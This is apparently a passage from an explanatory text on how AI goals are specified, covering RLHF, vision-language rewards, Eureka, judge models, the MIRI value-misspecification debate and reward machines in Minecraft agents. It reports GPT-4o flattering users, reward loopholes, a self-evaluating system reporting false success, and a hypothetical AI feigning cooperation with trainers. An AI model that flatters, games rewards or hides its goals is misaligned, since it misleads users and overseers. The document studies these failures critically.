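Written answers pose the same difficulty as backflips. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fixed metrics evaluate language poorly. Researchers began adapting preference learning to language models in 2019, and *CAMEL* (2026) credits it with large gains in summarising by 2020 and in following instructions by 2022. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT made it famous.

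Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate good answers. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score those with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective in the last step is roughly

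$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer and $r$ is the reward model. The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those people compared, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

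Lambert shows what a model does before any of this training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, correctly continued with George W. Bush. It then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders, although a reader would have wanted only the answer.

Some newer methods skip part of the procedure. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without first training a separate reward model.

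### What leading laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes three kinds of training that turn a base model into a product: instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. He sees preference training as mostly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a practical example of this kind of mixture. To update GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the company trained it on ideal responses written by people or by other models, then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users liked them. OpenAI calls choosing and weighting the signals "a difficult question".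 So people who train models on human feedback still have to design a reward, although they now build it from learned parts.

Anthropic gives less detail. Its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also states that this stage of training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a written constitution. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats both statements. The cards show that the practice continues in frontier models, but not how much of the training depends on human choices.

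### The costs of relying on people

The most obvious cost of learning an objective from people is their labour. Christiano and colleagues reduced it by training a reward model to extend people's judgements to behaviour they had not assessed, so people had to assess less than 1 percent of what the agent did. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

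Those comparisons were cheap because the clips were short enough for contractors to judge each pair in three to five seconds. At the price of the 2022 Minecraft evaluation, 5,500 comparisons would cost about $27,000, and nobody knows whether that many would be enough to teach a machine what a good village house looks like. Developers can also replace some of the human judges. *CAMEL* describes a shift toward AI judges and models that criticise their own answers against written principles.

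Judges also disagree with one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. In Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, agents trained on people's comparisons often did only about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer comparisons from a program that knew the true score. They suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace of work as possible reasons.

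If judges disagree only through carelessness, more comparisons will average out the errors, but they won't remove real differences of taste. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer a handsome house in a bad spot and 40 percent prefer a plain house in a good one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the handsome house a reward about 0.4 higher, and an agent that maximises the reward builds it every time, so the minority's preference has no effect on what gets built. Shah and colleagues concede in a footnote that learning from feedback can match some particular person's judgement but can't settle what to do when reasonable people differ. A written reward doesn't settle it either, since it leaves the decision to whoever wrote it.

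People also can't penalise what they can't see. Several of the original robot tasks subtracted points for straining the motors, but viewers can't see this strain on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That was fair in an experiment, but a factory would still have to pay for worn-out motors. With language models, people may not notice that a pleasant answer is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

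Giving judges more information can help. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips made each comparison more useful. They suspected that short clips had confused the judges of Q*bert, a game in which the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. OpenAI responded by giving more weight to expert testers, some of whom had felt before the release that the model was slightly "off". The company had overruled them because users in a trial liked the new version. Both remedies depend on someone being able to notice the error, because preference training will reward a wrong answer that looks right to every available judge.

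Finally, many different rewards fit the same evidence, as with the grass whose penalty might be 4 or 40, and this is true of comparisons as well as demonstrations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. Playfulness and goblins evidently appeared together often enough for the signal to favour both, and the model also began using such words more in conversations where nobody had selected that personality. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the signal, so the fault may lie in something other than human judgements.

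Russell's group proposes that the robot keep all the reward functions that fit the evidence and act cautiously where they differ, as it does at the edge of the lava. Christiano and colleagues put a version of this into practice by training several reward models and showing people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. These differences were a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

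Keeping every candidate reward function also helps only if the right one is among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of terrain features. They note that if the robot perceived terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would capture what Alice wants, and no amount of evidence from her would lead the robot to the right reward function.

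## Letting a model interpret the description

A model trained on large amounts of human writing and captioned pictures starts with far more concepts than a robot that perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. It has probably processed thousands of pictures of waterfalls and people's opinions about which are beautiful. When the Minecraft organisers asked for "a beautiful waterfall" without defining beauty, they relied on their readers having this background. If a model has it too, the description may be enough to specify the task.

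The strongest argument for letting a model interpret the description is that a user could set a new task by typing a sentence, because a pretrained model has already learned what people tend to mean by many words. A written reward requires somebody to put the goal into numbers, and learning from people usually requires new demonstrations or comparisons for each new goal. The pretrained model might help both to interpret the sentence and to check whether an attempt fits it.

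Researchers have let models interpret task descriptions in three ways. A model scores how well a situation matches the description, a language model writes the reward function as code, or a model carries out the instruction itself, sometimes with a second model judging the result.

### Scoring how well a picture matches the words

Early researchers had to teach a network the link between words and situations from scratch. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model for an agent that moves coloured blocks on a small grid. Given an instruction and a picture of the grid, the model estimated the probability that the picture showed the instruction completed. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever this probability exceeded one half, and 0 otherwise. This avoided having to program a reward for instructions such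 as "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which would have to accept the L in any position and orientation and ignore blocks of other colours.

The researchers trained the reward model on correct final states paired with their instructions, which counted as successes, and on states the agent had reached, which counted as failures. As the agent improved, this became a problem because many of the states labeled as failures were successes. The researchers fixed it by discarding the 75 percent of the agent's states that the reward model scored highest and using only the rest as failures.

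The agent followed instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square, 99.5 percent of the time, and did equally well on instructions the researchers had left out of training. They had decided that "above" should mean directly above, and the reward model learned this from the examples. Looser instructions, such as arranging blocks into a given shape, were harder. The agent built the right shape in 92 percent of attempts when only the four blocks it needed were present, but in 24 percent when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

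Another test shows why it helps to learn the goal separately from the actions. Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, and the agent's success on instructions involving them fell from 98 to 52 percent. The reward model could still recognise the goal, so they used it to train the agent further, and success rose to 69.3 percent. The method's main drawback was the amount of data it needed. The best results on spatial relations required more than 100,000 examples, in a world with only 990 possible instructions.

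Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave language a smaller role. They worked with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent may explore for a long time before it earns anything. Crowd workers wrote instructions for three-second clips of the game, and a network learned to estimate whether an instruction fitted the mix of actions an agent had taken. For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", for example, it would look for a high share of jumps and moves to the left. The agent then received an extra reward at each step:

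$$R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the network's probability that the actions so far fit the instruction minus its probability that they don't, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward when the fit improves and loses reward when it worsens. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that was best under the original reward stays best after this addition. Across 15 tasks, agents with the extra reward completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. The language helped agents learn faster, but each task was still defined by its own programmed reward of one point for reaching the goal.

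Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the programmed reward and the task-specific training data. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from pictures and their captions. One network turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for an image. Training makes the embedding of a picture point in a similar direction to that of its caption. The reward for a state $s$ is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the description $d$ and the embedding of a picture of the state:

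$$R(s) = \frac{L(d)\cdot I(s)}{\|L(d)\|\,\|I(s)\|}$$

$L$ is the language network and $I$ is the image network. As a made-up example with embeddings of only two numbers, suppose the description's embedding is $(4, 3)$. A picture with the embedding $(3, 4)$ gets a reward of $24/25 = 0.96$, and a picture with the embedding $(-3, 4)$ gets 0. Real embeddings are far longer, but the calculation is the same.

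The researchers described each task for a simulated humanoid in a single sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A rater watched 100 attempts at each task and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts, and never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

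Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the simulated robot can't stand on one leg because its feet are round. They think the two arm poses failed because a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, so CLIP can't reliably tell them apart. The simulator's colours and camera angle also mattered. Kneeling succeeded in only 36 percent of attempts with the original settings. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100. The size of the model mattered even more, as the success rate for kneeling was zero with all but the largest of four versions of CLIP.

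They also tried adding a second sentence that describes the normal situation, in this case "a humanoid robot". If $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ are the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the picture, each scaled to length 1, the adjusted reward is

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{s}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{s})$ is the point closest to $\mathbf{s}$ on the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. That line captures the difference between a robot and a kneeling robot, so moving $\mathbf{s}$ toward it removes details such as the background. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the plain cosine similarity. For kneeling, intermediate values of $\alpha$ brought the reward closer to human labels, and the improvement was larger for the smaller models.

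This reward would probably fail in the waterfall task. It scores one picture at a time, so an agent facing a natural waterfall would earn as much as one that had built its own. Minecraft's blocks also look unlike most photographs. Rocamonde and colleagues mention an earlier project that used a lot of labelled data from the game to train a CLIP model to give rewards in Minecraft. They also warn that the reward will be wrong if the sentence leaves out part of what the person intends.

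Robotics researchers have since moved toward models that estimate how far an attempt has progressed. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several, including ReWiND and Robometer. ReWiND learns from a few demonstrations and creates artificial failures by rewinding recordings. Robometer learns from estimates of progress in each frame and from comparisons of whole attempts. Both supplement a general model's existing training with robot data.

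### Having a language model write the reward function

A language model can also turn the description into a reward function that people can read. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, excluding its reward function. GPT-4 then wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each.

The system then revises the best candidate. It sends GPT-4 a text summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4's first reward added a term for the correct angle to a term for the distance between the fingertips and the object. Later versions made the angle term more sensitive, replaced the distance formula, added a penalty for spinning too fast and gave the three terms weights of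 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 candidates per task.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. In a test on nine tasks, removing the summary of the reward's separate parts lowered the average score by 28.6 percent. Eureka also improved rewards that people had written. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This fits the Hungry Thirsty experiment, in which participants understood the goal but often wrote rewards that encouraged something else.

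However, Eureka starts with more than a description. It picks the best candidate using a fitness function, a program that a person wrote in advance to measure how well the trained policy does the task. On 20 of the 29 tasks, this function reported only success or failure. Eureka therefore automates the step from a known measure of success to a reward that an algorithm can learn from. Whoever wrote the fitness function had already closed the gap of measurement. Eureka had an advantage in the comparison with human rewards, since it chose its rewards by the same measure that the researchers used to compare them. The human rewards had an advantage too, because the training settings had been tuned for them.

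Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want and that many open-ended tasks have none. In one experiment, they replaced it with a person who described in words what was wrong with a humanoid's running. Twenty other people then compared videos of the resulting humanoid with videos of one trained on the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran a little more slowly but more steadily.

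A reward that works in simulation can also fail on a real robot. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a reward that Eureka found purely in simulation left a real four-legged robot standing still. A follow-up system, DrEureka, instructed the language model to consider safety and used it to set how widely the simulator varied physical conditions. With DrEureka's best policy, the robot walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed one. Another follow-up, Eurekaverse, uses a language model to write obstacle courses that get harder as the robot improves. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that this training worked on a real robot and outperformed training on human-designed courses.

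More recent systems give the model more information and let it make more of the decisions. In *RDA* (2026), a model watches what the robot does and diagnoses what went wrong, whereas Eureka's summary contains only numbers. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a Eureka-style system built on GPT-6 Astra writes its own simulated task and evaluator, then compares the candidate rewards itself. It can therefore start from the description alone, without a fitness function written by a person. However, a single misreading of the description could end up in both the reward and the evaluator, and a high score would then hide the mistake. If the evaluator for a village house only checked for walls and a roof, the system would find rewards that produce walls and a roof, and report success.

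Reward code is also limited to the variables that the environment provides. To reward a beautiful waterfall, it would have to call another model that can look at the picture.

### Following the instruction directly

A model can act on a task description directly, without a reward function. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model writes the program that controls a robot, observes one trial, and rewrites the program. A Eureka-style system instead trains a policy for thousands of steps after each draft of the reward function. Rewriting the controller therefore takes much less compute and time, but it reaches lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

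Other systems take the description as an input to a policy that has already learned many tasks. Chatbots work this way, and so do many robot controllers. The description doesn't have to provide a training signal because the training is already over. But the developers still needed a signal when they taught the model to follow instructions, and they usually got it from examples and human preferences. The advantage is that they can train the model once instead of training it again for every request.

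Robots still follow written instructions much less reliably than chatbots do. *Zero-WAM* (2026) compares two systems on a real two-armed robot. LingBot-VA, which received detailed written descriptions of the tasks, succeeded 43.3 percent of the time. Zero-WAM, which received a video of a person doing the task, succeeded 53.3 percent of the time. When the robot had to move three objects in a particular order, LingBot-VA succeeded 10.0 percent of the time and Zero-WAM 33.3 percent. A video may convey an order of movements better than a sentence, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using words.

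### Judge models

However a system learns a described task, its attempts have to be evaluated. A judge model is a language or vision model that scores attempts against a description or a list of criteria. Unlike CLIP's cosine similarity, it can evaluate a whole video, including the order of events. It can also score attempts at a new task without people first comparing examples, which the reward models trained on backflips required.

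*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for robots that takes an instruction and a video and scores the attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Most public recordings show robots succeeding, so the researchers first had to create more examples of failure. For some, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot successfully putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

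Lee and colleagues measured a judge's error as the average distance between its score and the correct one. These artificial failures reduced the error of the smaller of their two models from 1.450 points to 0.845. The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.665. GPT-5 had an error of 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robots, had an error of 0.906. GPT-5's error varied widely, from under 0.3 points on one set of recordings to nearly 1.4 on another.

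They then used the judges' scores as rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not seen in training. In one, the arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and in the other it had to pull out a drawer. The success rates come from 20 trials per task:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
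| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The gap between 80 and 90 percent is only two of 20 trials, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the two judges on the monkey task is much harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that in 2025 even a model specialised for robots could be a poor source of rewards for a task that people can judge easily. RoboReward 8B, which had learned from thousands of scored successes and failures, was a much better source. Both tasks are short, and Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

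A judge should also give the same attempt the same score when someone rephrases the instruction without changing its meaning. *D&A* (2026) provides a way to test this. It includes recordings of 14 real tasks, such as sorting candy or spelling a word with blocks, and ten wordings of each instruction.

### Does understanding a request make the goal safe?

If models can tell what people mean, the old worry that AI will take instructions too literally may be less serious than it seemed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, often illustrated this worry with stories about servants. In an essay by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders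 a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that MIRI should now consider the problem easier than it did. He separates the task of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the task of getting an AI to care about maximising it. In his reading, MIRI expected both to be hard. He argues that GPT-4 had gone a long way toward solving the first, because it usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers about which outcomes are good. In his view, developers would soon be able to ask a similar model about any outcome and use its answer as the function's output.

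Barnett's main point is that the old scenarios assumed a general AI would follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. He restated this a year later because many readers thought he was arguing that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people. He doesn't argue that, nor does he argue that GPT-4 cares about human values.

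Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements accurately. In his view, it is much easier to get human values into an AI's model of the world than into its preferences, and progress on the first is little evidence of progress on the second. He compared progress on the first to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but were never the obstacle. The complexity of human values still matters on this view, because developers have to get that detail into the AI's preferences.

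Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why preferences should be harder to train than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs will fail at many tasks, so almost any training will push it toward true ones. Wrong preferences need not cause such failures, since an AI can be excellent at astrophysics without caring about people. One commenter objected that developers can correct preferences themselves by penalising bad behaviour as consistently as false answers. Bensinger replied that an AI might want something unrelated, such as calculating digits of pi, but believe that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get it. It would behave exactly like an AI with the right goal, so training would reward both equally.

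The robot experiments are a small test of Barnett's proposal, because they use a model's rating of an outcome as the function to maximise. RoboReward came close to a human judge on the drawer task, so the proposal can work for a short task with a visible result. The arm's poor results on the monkey task using Gemini's scores show that even a judge specialised for robots can fall short. But this failure probably doesn't count against Barnett's claim about understanding, because a model that can't tell from a video whether a toy is on a towel has a problem with perception and may still interpret the instruction correctly. Barnett's evidence is strongest on the gap of meaning and weaker on the gap of measurement.

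Ordinary language models also support MIRI's distinction between knowing and pursuing. The base version of Llama 3.1 had learned who was president in 2006, but it was trained to continue text rather than to help a reader. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users could probably have recognised flattery if asked.

These examples show that understanding doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, but they don't show that the right behaviour is hard to produce, since further training turns base models into useful assistants. Barnett's restated argument is also about what models do, so a reply about what they understand doesn't fully answer it. But good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't rule out Bensinger's case, because an AI that was only pretending to cooperate would behave well too.

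Bensinger has conceded part of the point about timing. Barnett quotes him as saying that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people in general science. Developers can therefore use models to interpret goals while the systems they are training are still weak enough to correct, a possibility missing from the genie stories. Barnett accepts that this leaves the second task unsolved. His standard for the first task is only "about as good as humans", and a judge that good may still make mistakes that a system can learn to exploit.

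## Combining hand-written task structure with learned parts

A judge model scoring a finished animal pen has to consider everything the description asked for at once, while a person building one starts with the steps: find flat ground, put up a fence, find some animals and lead them in. People can often list a task's steps even when they couldn't write a formula for how good the result is. For their winning Minecraft agent, Goecks and colleagues wrote the steps themselves and used machine learning for the parts they couldn't write.

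The team also had few alternatives. The competition supplied 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, not all successful, and allowed four days of training across all four tasks. The team tried training policies to imitate people doing whole tasks, but these performed poorly.

### How the KAIROS agent worked

Team KAIROS's agent saw the game at only 64 by 64 pixels, so it needed a way to recognize what was in front of it. People labelled 81,888 frames from the recordings, using 13 labels such as "has cave", "facing wall", "has animals" and "none", and a neural network learned to predict the labels. More than half of the labels were "none" and only 0.81 percent were for standing in a pen with the animals, so the team sampled the rarer labels more often during training.

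A second network steered the agent. For each task, the team cloned a navigation policy from the recordings after removing every action except movement. The policy could then learn how people walk around a mountain without having to learn the rare moment when they pour the water.

The agent also needed to find its way back to places it had seen, but the competition's rules barred it from reading its location from the game. The team instead estimated the agent's position from the actions it took. A Minecraft player walks 4.317 metres a second and the simulator runs at 20 frames a second, so each frame of walking adds 0.216 metres in the direction the agent faces. The agent used these estimates to keep a map, and marked where the classifier had recognised animals, water or open ground. The estimate went wrong whenever the agent got stuck. For example, two seconds of walking into a wall would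 shift its position on the map by 8.6 metres.

A hand-written state machine connected these parts. It is a list of stages, with a rule for when to move from one to the next. In the animal pen task, it worked as follows:

1. The navigation policy walks the agent around until the classifier reports an open space of about six by six blocks.
2. The agent builds a pen by repeating the recorded actions of a person who built one.
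3. It uses the map to walk to the nearest place where it saw animals, or explores if it hasn't seen any.
4. It holds out food so that the animals follow it.
5. It uses the map to lead them back to the pen.
6. Once inside with the animals, it leaves, turns around and throws a snowball to end the attempt.

A separate script took over whenever the classifier detected that the agent was swimming, and got it out of the water.

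This procedure only needs to detect when each step is done, which is much easier than scoring the finished pen. But it leaves out parts of the task description. None of the steps checks that the pen is next to a house. The classifier has a single label for pigs, horses, cows, sheep and chickens, so it can't confirm that the agent has penned two of the same kind. In the waterfall task, the label "good waterfall view" means only that water is in view. The team made the waterfall look better by having the agent stack a few blocks on the mountain top before pouring, but they never measured how it looked.

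### What the comparison with simpler agents found

Goecks and colleagues compared the hybrid with two simpler agents and with recordings of people. One of the simpler agents was a policy cloned from the recordings alone. The other, which they call "engineered", was the hybrid with its learned navigation replaced by a script that moved at random. Seven judges watched pairs of videos and said which player had done the task best, which was fastest and which seemed most human. A rating system turned their 268 comparisons into scores. These are the ratings for doing the task best:

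| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| Village house | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The hybrid's lead over the cloned agent is fairly convincing overall and is largest in the waterfall task. The two perform almost equally in the cave task, perhaps because finding a cave is mostly walking and leaves little structure to add by hand.

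The hybrid's overall lead over the engineered agent is much weaker evidence, because it is only 1.3 points and each agent's rating has a standard deviation of about 1.4. In the house task, the engineered agent leads by 2 points, though that gap is also small compared with the uncertainty. The 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six possible pairings, so each pairing got only about 11 per task.

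The engineered agent also kept the classifier trained on 81,888 human-labelled frames, so comparing it with the hybrid tests whether learned navigation beats random wandering. It can't show how hand-written structure would do without any learning. The cloned agent did not have those labels, so some of the hybrid's lead over it may come from the extra human labelling.

The hybrid was rated higher than people in the waterfall task, but it may not have been better than a person who was trying. The human videos were picked at random from the competition's recordings, and Goecks and colleagues note that the players weren't always able or willing to do what the description asked.

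### The 2022 winner

GoUp, the team that won the next year's competition, divided the work in a similar way. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that the team noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, looks for a target such as a cave, and then does something there. For the walking, GoUp fine-tuned VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. It trained other networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, using about 26,000 labelled images, less than a third as many as KAIROS had used. A hand-written state machine switched control between the parts.

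GoUp's scripts did more checking than those of KAIROS. When a network detected flat ground, a script made the agent act and compared the pictures from before and after to confirm that the ground was flat. The agent could then level the ground by digging or placing blocks, and moved elsewhere if that failed. To build a house, it ran separate routines for pillars, walls and doors, choosing each according to what it saw. KAIROS's agent replayed a recording, which can't adjust to a misplaced block.

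Every team in 2022 could start from VPT. Milani and colleagues found that all the agents could navigate the world and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. GoUp had scripted much of this, so its win is some evidence that the hand-written structure helped.

### Reward machines

The state machines of KAIROS and GoUp control the agent's actions. A reward machine uses the same kind of diagram only to set the agent's rewards, and the agent learns which actions to take. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of stages connected by arrows, each with an event and a reward. After every action, a "labelling function" identifies which events have occurred. If one of them matches an arrow from the current stage, the machine moves along that arrow and the agent receives the arrow's reward. The agent can see the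 current stage, which gives it the kind of memory it would need to match the two walls of a house.

The animal pen could have a reward machine with three stages:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pen | The agent completes a fence with a gate | Empty pen | 0 |
| Empty pen | Two animals of the same kind are inside | Animals inside | 0 |
| Animals inside | The gate is shut and the agent is outside | Finished | 1 |

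Some villages already have pens with animals in them. An agent rewarded for having a pen and two cows in view would earn that reward by walking up to one of these pens. The reward machine gives no reward for this, because the agent hasn't yet completed a fence.

An untrained agent would almost never reach the single reward at the end, so it would have nothing to learn from. Giving it one point for each completed stage would provide earlier rewards but create a loophole. Animals can escape, so the machine needs an arrow from "animals inside" back to "empty pen", and the agent could earn points forever by letting the cows out and luring them back in, much like the boat circling its lagoon in CoastRunners.

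A safer method gives each stage a value and pays for changes in value:

$$R = r + \gamma\,v(u') - v(u)$$

Here $r$ is the reward on the arrow, $u$ and $u'$ are the stages before and after the action, $v$ is the value of a stage and $\gamma$ is the discount. This is the kind of formula that Goyal and colleagues used in Montezuma's Revenge, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, calculate the values by working backwards from the final reward and taking off 10 percent for each arrow. This gives 0.9 for "animals inside", 0.81 for "empty pen" and 0.729 for "no pen", while "finished" has a value of 0. With their discount of 0.99, the agent earns:

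- $0.99 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0.073$ for completing the fence
- $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0.081$ for getting the animals inside
- $1 + 0 - 0.9 = 0.1$ for shutting the gate
- $0.99 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.098$ if the animals escape

Letting the cows out and luring them back now loses 0.017 each time. The agent still gets some reward for completing each stage.

An agent can also learn faster if the training algorithm has access to the machine's stages. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. If it wanders into the office without coffee, ordinary training teaches it only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. Their method also works out what reward the same steps would have earned at the later stage, when the agent has coffee, so it learns the way to the office before it has found any. They tested this on ten tasks in a simple grid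 world modelled on Minecraft, such as getting iron and wood and then using a factory to make a bridge. Agents trained this way did far better than those trained the ordinary way.

Another approach is to train a separate policy for each stage. The agent often learns quickly this way but can be short-sighted. Toro Icarte and colleagues had a simulated robot run back and forth between two points. With separate policies, it ran at full speed until it reached each point, overshot, and completed about six laps. When it learned the task as a whole, it slowed down before turning and completed nine. KAIROS's agent was similarly short-sighted. It built its pen on the first open ground it found, however far it would then have to lead the animals.

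A reward machine also has limited memory, so it can't keep an unlimited count of something like the agent's visits to a place. Somebody still has to supply the labelling function. This is trivial in the coffee task because the program tracks the agent's square. For the pen, the labelling function would have to recognise a complete fence and two animals of the same kind from the picture on the screen.

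### Having models write the machine and detect the stages

Parac and Ardon designed RM-VLM to give both jobs to pretrained models. A language model selects the relevant events from the task descriptions, such as "the drawer is open", and uses them to write a reward machine for each task. A vision model serves as the labelling function by answering a question about each event from recorded images. In their experiments, Gemma-4-31B, an open model that accepts both text and images, did both jobs.

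The vision model makes mistakes, and a single false report could move the machine to the wrong stage, so RM-VLM keeps a probability for each stage. For example, suppose an agent on a grid must reach a red object, and every object is either a circle or a triangle. If the vision model reports "red" but neither shape, at least one of those results must be wrong. If the model detects 90 percent of true events and gives false alarms 5 percent of the time, the calculated chance that the agent has reached the object is 6 percent. If the model reports both "red" and "circle", the chance is 84 percent.

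Parac and Ardon tested the method on 12 tasks: four in a grid world, four with a simulated robot arm and four in a 3D room. The agents learned from existing recordings. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent by cloning and another with a reward from the same vision model, which had to judge whether the whole task was complete. They also trained an RM-VLM agent with perfect labels in place of the vision model's. These are the success rates on five of the tasks:

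| Task | Cloning | Whole-task judge | RM-VLM | RM-VLM, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green, then a blue triangle | 22% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Open the drawer and the window | 60% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 9% | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 1% | 0% | 73% | 72% |
| Pick up a red, a blue, then a green ball, but never a box | 16% | 18% | 56% | 58% |

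RM-VLM beat the simpler methods on all 12 tasks. This suggests that a vision model gives a more useful reward when it answers small questions and a reward machine keeps track of the answers.

The gap between 53 and 97 percent in the locking task shows how much bad labels can lower the success rate. The vision model was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59 percent of frames. The window was open in 36 percent of them, so always answering "no" would have been right more often. The learning algorithm also mattered. With a different one, the agent succeeded at the locking task 92 percent of the time using the same faulty labels, although that algorithm did worse on the tasks involving the cube.

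Parac and Ardon trained all these agents with reward machines written by experts. They separately tested whether the language model could write the machines, and in 114 of 120 trials it produced one equivalent to the expert's. The results are promising for both parts of the method, but they don't include an agent trained with a machine that the language model wrote from a sentence.

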